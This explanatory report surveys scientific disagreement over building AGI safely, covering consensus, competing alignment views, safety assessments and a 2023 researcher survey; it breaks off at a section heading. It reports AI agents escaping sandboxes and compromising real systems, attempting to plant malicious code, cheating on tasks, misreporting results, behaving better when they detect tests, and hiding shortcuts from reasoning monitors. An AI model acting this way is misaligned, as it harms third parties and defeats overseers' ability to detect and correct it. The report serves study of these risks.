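# Scientific disagreement about building AGI safely, and what it means for policy

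## What a scientific consensus on safe AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. AI researchers disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, whether anyone knows how to prevent one, and whether development should slow down. People on all sides of such disputes appeal to scientific consensus. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes it a formal condition, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is, among other things, broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe. Judging how close the field is to meeting that condition requires knowing what its terms mean.

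### The basic terms

Researchers have never settled on one definition of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) say that the term is nebulous and its criteria keep changing. They define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and test for it by dividing human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

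That score is out of date, but the unevenness behind it shows why claims about AGI are hard to settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so a system with one deep gap fails however strong it is elsewhere. The same system could qualify as AGI under a definition based on the economic value of its work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both his definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues because a standard drawn from human abilities is not general. So when two researchers give different odds that AGI will go badly, the reason may be that they have different systems in mind.

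*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas AGI only has to match a capable person. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many definitions, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar description of a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest".

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Even a perfectly aligned system is not automatically safe, because it could faithfully serve a malicious user. Such a system would fail the stricter standard of writers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machine objectives to match human values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which cites Russell, criticizes work on "loss of control" for often leaving control undefined. It adds that people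 could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes one. These estimates are widely quoted but often not comparable, because they differ in what they count as doom, what period they cover and what they assume. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence, if built, would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that there is a 20% chance of anyone building it this century. That person would answer 50% if asked to assume that superintelligence is built, but 10% (half of 20%) if asked how likely it is to be built this century and cause a catastrophe.

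### Why the question became urgent in 2026

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. During 2026 two of those companies reported fast progress towards *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. They wrote that the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, but that Anthropic had not reached that point. A month earlier Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

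OpenAI followed in September with *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said OpenAI was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely. Some researchers distrust such announcements. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of a "hype train", and Scientific American noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing only days before it called for the option of a pause. If OpenAI's date is roughly right, though, scientists had about eighteen months from the announcement to reach any agreement before an automated AI researcher was built.

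### Danger, method and policy

"Is AGI safe?" combines three questions that people can answer separately. The first is how large the danger is, meaning how probable an existential catastrophe is and over what period. The second is whether there is a method, supported by evidence, that would make AGI safe. The third is what governments should do. They might leave developers alone, regulate them, or press for a *slowdown* (developing more slowly), a *pause* (stopping for a set time) or a *prohibition* (a ban until stated conditions hold). The first two are hard questions of fact. The third also depends on values and politics, including how much the delayed benefits are worth, whether rivals would stop too, and how much people trust governments with the power to enforce a ban.

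The companies' positions show that people can agree about whether a safe method exists and still disagree about policy. OpenAI concedes that it has no safe route to full recursive self-improvement. The people who signed the 2025 statement share that premise, at least implicitly, since they want a ban until scientists agree that developers can proceed safely. OpenAI is continuing anyway, and promises to slow or stop if it meets a risk it cannot contain. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good and expects it would join one if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but it argues that pausing alone would mostly change which developer leads.

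People who disagree about the danger can still come close to agreeing on policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has a good deal of sympathy for their view that policy should rest on established science, because she expects that looser norms would bring vaccine bans sooner than careful AI rules. However, she also thinks that for AI these cautious norms have a serious chance of getting everyone killed.

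Documents that are called a "consensus", or that many experts put their names to, need the same sorting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records agreement on what to research, which is different from agreement that a method works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the call for a ban, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. Such a group could work on one text partly because it makes no policy recommendations and does not claim to represent each contributor's views. The report records no agreement on the danger itself. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies widely, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

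The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that we lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. This finding leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. The panel's mandate was to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it rules out prescribing policy.

### Consensus and majority

A scientific consensus is agreement among the relevant experts that rests on shared evidence. A vote can produce a majority without any evidence. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of the Indiana House of Representatives, which voted in 1897 for a bill that redefined pi.

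Under the right conditions, the number of people who agree is evidence that they are right. The simplest form of Condorcet's jury theorem is that if each member of a group is right with a probability above one half, and the members judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In a group of 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. As Miller notes, it is unclear which real cases meet the theorem's conditions. For AGI, there is no obvious way to check that the average researcher does better than a coin toss, and researchers who read the same papers and work for the same few employers hardly judge independently.

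Consensus does not require unanimity. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists deny it, because universities teach the link as fact and doctors base treatment on it. How people came to agree matters more than whether everyone does. The sociologist Steve Fuller distinguishes "essential" consensus, where a group decides together by shared standards of evidence, from "accidental" consensus, where individuals arrive at the same belief for their own reasons. The standard example of accidental consensus is agreement among survey respondents, who may not have understood the question in the same way.

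Miller's own test asks whether knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. Three conditions make that likely, and each is a matter of degree:

- The parties use the same terms and the same standards of evidence.
- Varied lines of evidence appear to point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially diverse in ways that bear on the subject.

The last condition guards against agreement that comes from a shared interest. Miller imagines many kinds of study all finding that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, with tobacco companies paying for every one. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that stricter methods of assessing evidence could prevent this problem without diversity. Either way, a consensus about AGI would invite suspicion if it existed only inside frontier companies or only among people who campaign against them. The lack of shared terms is the more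 immediate difficulty, because AGI has competing definitions and "control" is vague.

Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly. Cotra cites a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The trial suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Cotra still thinks scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, since fast progress also gives them a lot to study.

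### Who counts as an expert

Experts on HIV are fairly easy to identify because virologists and physicians have studied the virus and its patients for decades and checked their predictions against the results. Experts on AGI are harder to identify because it hasn't been built, so nobody has a record of being right about it.

Each group of candidates has part of the relevant knowledge. Engineers at frontier companies know the newest systems best, including unreleased ones, but their employers have a lot of money at stake. Academic researchers in machine learning understand the techniques, but many have never worked on safety. Safety researchers have thought hardest about the danger, but many presumably chose the field because it already worried them. *Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but questions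 about existential catastrophe may take longer to resolve.

Rival claims to expertise can distort a consensus as well as complicate it. In 1956, leading American geneticists drafted a joint report on the biological effects of atomic radiation and hid their major disagreements about safe doses. According to historical research that Miller cites, they did so partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they believed the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

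The UN chose a broad panel, with 40 members drawn from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries (Shein 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it jointly, and its members include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Such breadth adds diversity but makes it harder to agree on standards of evidence, which is roughly why Stegenga objects to too much diversity. A narrower group is hard to define. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed that only intellectual capacity and relevant expertise should earn people a place in a scientific debate. Alvin Goldman replied that, on a permissive reading, creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals could satisfy Longino's rules. Similarly, AI researchers who are worried and those who aren't can each regard their own group as the relevant experts.

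### Median and mean

Experts' probabilities will differ however the experts are chosen, but reports usually combine them into a single figure, which is called *pooling*. The two most common methods are the median, which is the middle value when the estimates are sorted, and the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of estimates.

Suppose five researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their median estimate is 5%, but their mean estimate is about 17%, more than three times as high.

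| Five estimates (%) | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 60 | 5 | 17.2 |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 99 | 5 | 25.0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 17, 17, 17, 17, 18 | 17 | 17.2 |

The median doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. It would stay the same if the most worried researcher moved from 60% to near certainty. That researcher's answer does affect the mean, but the mean alone doesn't show how much. The 60% answer makes up about 70% of the total, and the mean of the other four is 6.5%. Changes among very low estimates barely affect the mean. If the least worried researcher said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would fall by two hundredths of a percentage point.

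Neither the median nor the mean shows how widely the estimates vary. The highest estimate in the original group is 600 times the lowest, yet the group has the same median as five people who all say 5%, and the same mean as five people whose answers cluster around 17%. Even five identical answers would be an accidental agreement in Fuller's sense, unless the five people had reached them together from the same evidence.

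## Whether researchers know how to build advanced AI safely

Developers have methods that make today's AI models behave well most of the time. Researchers disagree about whether those methods, or later versions of them, will still work on AI much more capable than the people overseeing it. Even optimistic alignment researchers mostly describe getting such AI to behave well as an unsolved problem. They disagree with pessimists about how hard the problem is and whether progress on current models counts as progress on it.

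### The case that current methods will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the most pessimistic position. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. Good scores don't show what the goals are either, because many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that uses contraception. An AI could similarly acquire a goal its developers never intended, and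 people might not notice until it had options it lacked in training. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, and without people able to interfere.

The final step is that developers could not rely on trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, but if a superintelligence killed its developers, they could not learn from the mistake. Their method would have to work on the first superintelligence, even though they could have tested it only on AI too weak to win a conflict with humans.

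Critics mostly dispute the middle step of this argument, the prediction that AI systems will have alien goals. Models that learn from human writing have so far acted more like people than like single-minded optimisers, and some researchers count this as evidence against the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that a system can learn to predict what people write without sharing their motives.

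### The case for step-by-step progress

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that nobody has solved the problem, but argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it increasingly looks solvable. He had worried about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Early models with a lot of this training gamed programming tests and deceived testers. In 2025 he wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he now says has not held up well.

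Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A second AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best one available. He concludes that simple changes help a lot, since some additional training data and prompts cut one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to essentially zero.

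He doesn't think this settles the matter for superintelligence. People can still understand what current models produce, but when they no longer can, he writes, improving a model will feel like chasing a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic also made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work without a clear right answer.

Leike proposes to get around this by starting with an easier task than aligning a superintelligence directly. Developers would first build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, while people can still check its work. That AI would then take on the harder problem. A reader commenting on the essay objects that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same ones. Such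 shared mistakes would violate the independence condition in Condorcet's theorem, discussed earlier. The commenter adds that every part of research involves judgment calls, so checkers could not isolate the risky ones.

Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger is less confident. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned". But according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy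 investment in safety.

### The case that methods are falling behind

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) shares one of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, that "AI is grown more than designed", but draws a more limited conclusion about pace. He judges that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He reports real progress, including that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but fears that capability may grow at least as fast.

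Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do its assigned task. Value alignment is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters most in the long run. It is difficult because good behaviour has to generalise. More capable models will face situations less and less like their training, and they need to keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching.

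Pachocki describes two main ways to train for this, each with a known weakness. Developers can reward a model for following a written set of principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a limit on manipulating people, he writes, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also steer a model towards patterns of good behavior in the text it first learned from. Enough later training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model learns to bend its well-meaning reasoning to fit the objective.

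Pachocki says that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, which makes checking a model arguably more important than the training techniques. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The company tries not to reward or penalise this text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He now finds that the method is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

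*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, similarly argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike could accept every trend Pachocki describes. The two differ mainly in how much weight they give the recent improvements.

### The case that safety lies in deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor think the other positions focus too much on the model. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of a persuasive email. A model asked to write one lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, because the harm lies in what the sender attaches and who receives it. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the scam. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends the argument to more powerful AI. Organisations can restrict what a system has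 access to, monitor it, audit it and keep the means to shut it off. They would also want it to prove reliable on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. On this view, the lack of a method for aligning superintelligence is much less alarming, because safety doesn't depend on the model alone.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, both supports and challenges this position. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's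 software.

The model could reach those people only because the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard for such tests, and had switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on a model's surroundings, and the institute has since changed its practice on internet access. However, the harm occurred during testing, before the kind of gradual rollout their argument relies on. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a system. A model that behaves well only when it detects supervision could also earn a good record on minor tasks and then misbehave later.

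### What joint assessments agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest joint assessment of these questions. Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". Getting a model to give harmful answers has become harder, but users still sometimes succeed. Current techniques lower the rate of ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and faulty code, but "not to the level required in many high-stakes settings". Bengio and colleagues describe layering several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses, and recommend no single one as sufficient.

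They also identify an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* stated the overall finding more bluntly: risk management techniques "remain fallible".

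Leike, Pachocki, Narayanan and Kapoor could all accept those sentences, and so could Yudkowsky and Soares, though the last two would presumably find them far too mild. The sentences establish that present safeguards have limits but leave open whether further work will remove them. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but were improving in relevant areas. Their evidence stops at December 2025, before the models in the two incidents of summer 2026 were released.

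AISI's findings changed in tone over the following year. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers needed several hours to find a general way past one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system it tested remained vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By May 2026 the institute had concluded that the foundations of human oversight of AI were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. That conclusion, in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on 25 interviews with experts. In December the institute's researchers wrote that "Alignment is not solved". Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a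 misbehaving model and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The two sets of findings don't conflict. The earlier findings concern how well models resist people who want harmful help, while the later ones concern how easily people can catch a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

### Measured misbehaviour can fall quickly

The strongest recent evidence for optimism comes from comparing successive models. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone in controlled tests to escape from sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that a model should not leave (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

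A controlled test is useful mainly for comparing one model with another. It doesn't estimate how often a model would escape in everyday use, because the testers choose the situations.

Rates of cheating can differ widely even between models from the same company. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark still in development at Goodhart Labs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated least, in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. Fable 5.2's answers seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the graders were wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

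A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee less harm. Anthropic's April 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported destructive actions in 0.8% of cases, down from 25% two generations earlier. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary, Anthropic also argued in the documentation that the model posed the greatest alignment risk of any Anthropic model so far, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The rate fell about 31-fold, so the expected harm per task would rise if the average incident became more than about 31 times as harmful.

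Progress has not been steady either. When Leike wrote in January 2026, the trend in his company's audits was strongly favourable. Before releasing Mythos 5 that June, Anthropic found that the model behaved roughly as well as an earlier one, Opus 4.8. The AISI incident followed within weeks. Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape from sandboxes, which fits Leike's view that developers can fix such problems, but the tests before Mythos 5's release had given little warning of this problem.

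### Models that recognise tests

The main reason to doubt the falling rates is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower, the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice the model made. The company counted these transcripts using tools that read a model's internal activity. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. If the awareness mostly made the model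 more careful, its audit results would look better than its behaviour in real use.

One small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In the post on Fable 5.2, peralice describes giving models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result is relevant to both.

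If a model can tell when it is being tested, tests can understate how often it cheats. Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tasks it believes are tests and 34% of all others, and that it recognises 96% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 8%, while the rate in real use would be 34%. A developer who saw only the 8% would have no way of knowing that the real rate was higher. The assumed figures come from different experiments, and combining them is only an illustration.

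Leike offers a counterexample from 2025. While training Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making the model more aware of tests. The finished model was both less aware and less misaligned, so awareness could not explain the improvement. Leike concluded that awareness had some effect, but a minor one. That was reasonable for Opus 4.5, though peralice's results suggest it may not hold for newer models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but they still disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

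Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that everything is simulated.

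Reading a model's reasoning would help to settle such questions if the reasoning were reliable, but a mistake at Google shows how easily training can make it unreliable. When penalizing a model for taking shortcuts, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. It then studied the effect in a small training run that was not used for any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

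Anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse. An optimist can reply that Google found the error, measured it and published the result, and that developers who know about the problem can avoid it.

### From present systems to more capable ones

Even if a model passed every test without recognising any of them as tests, that would not settle whether researchers know how to build advanced AI safely. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a true rate of misbehaviour of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This limit applies only to the same model in the same kinds of situation, and people will use a more capable successor for work that nobody gave to the old model.

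A model might leave its overseers' controls alone because it has good values or because it couldn't defeat them, and these explanations are hard to distinguish by testing weak models. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this point. It implies that good behaviour so far is limited evidence that more capable models will behave well, but it doesn't show that they will behave badly. Bad behaviour in present models is also limited evidence about later ones, since developers may correct it before it matters.

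Leike proposes moving in small steps, so that each new model is only slightly more capable than the one researchers have just studied. The plan is more plausible if capability grows smoothly and developers have time to pause and study each model. But Leike warns that automated research could speed up progress and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. A sound theory of generalisation would let researchers predict how a model will behave in situations they can't test, but Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

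## Surveys that ask researchers for a probability of extinction

Nobody can yet test the systems that researchers disagree about most, so much of the evidence on the size of the danger comes from asking researchers for estimates. The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results from the first three rounds are public. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", and the notice was still there in June 2026.

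The latest detailed results therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and before any of the models, incidents and company announcements described in the sections above. Many respondents may have changed their minds since.

### Who took part in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues to take a survey. The venues were the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025 and added results from 2022.

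Anyone can check a rule that selects people by where they publish, and the rule keeps the organisers' opinions about who is an expert out of the sample. But it selects for recent success in AI research, which is different from knowledge of safety or skill at forecasting. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The rule also misses engineers at frontier companies who don't publish.

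The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded more often than people offered nothing, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only a random part of the sample. On several topics, it also varied the wording between random groups. These groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers is a sign that the wording mattered.

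Many of the questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher standard than AGI, since matching people isn't enough, but a system could meet it without being a superintelligence. The pooled forecast was a 10% chance of reaching this stage by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption.

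### The extinction questions and their answers

Nearly all respondents answered a general question in which they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The question gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

Each respondent then got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked what probability the respondent put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to an existential catastrophe as defined earlier. The questions differed in the cause they specified, and one included a time limit.

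| Question | Answers | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Share giving at least 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |
| General question, "extremely bad" outcomes | 2,704 | 5 | 9 | 38 |

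Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the first version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of those who answered it gave 19% or more, while half gave 5% or less.

Even so, on the general question, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. Together, these figures imply that about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction. They made up more than half of everyone who saw that much risk, so respondents don't divide neatly into a worried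 camp and a hopeful one.

Respondents also took many nearer dangers seriously. The team asked about half of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information caused the most concern, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme", and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

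Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify which people, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

### Alignment, safety research and the speed of progress

Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI would do literally what people ask, even when they want something else. A small majority thought the argument pointed to a serious problem, with 41% calling it "very important" and another 13% placing it among the most important problems in the field. The problem seemed harder than other problems in AI to 36% of respondents, and much harder to 21%. But respondents did not generally think it was more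 valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Perhaps many felt it could wait, since the pooled forecast put high-level machine intelligence more than twenty years away.

These answers don't show whether researchers thought that a working method existed. The closest evidence comes from a question about whether, by 2028, users would be able to know a typical leading AI system's true reasons for a choice. Only 20% gave this better than even odds, while 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Most respondents therefore already doubted an ability that developers would later try to rely on when they read a model's chain of thought.

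The team also presented respondents with the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Leike fears this kind of speed-up. The median respondent gave the argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct.

Respondents agreed more widely on safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it more priority than it had. The team defined it broadly as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, such as making models easier to interpret or studying policy. Someone who cared only about biased or unreliable software could therefore agree without believing in any risk of extinction.

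Respondents were split on what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8 |
| Current speed | 26.9 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9 |
| Much slower | 4.8 |

In all, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster, even though the median respondent saw a 5% chance of something like extinction. These views are compatible if respondents valued the benefits highly or doubted that going slower would make AI safer. Because the instruction covered all projects, respondents did not have to worry that rivals would pull ahead, which is Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. The answers are therefore weak evidence of support for a pause by one company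 or country, and the question offered no option to stop.

### Whether the people who answered were typical

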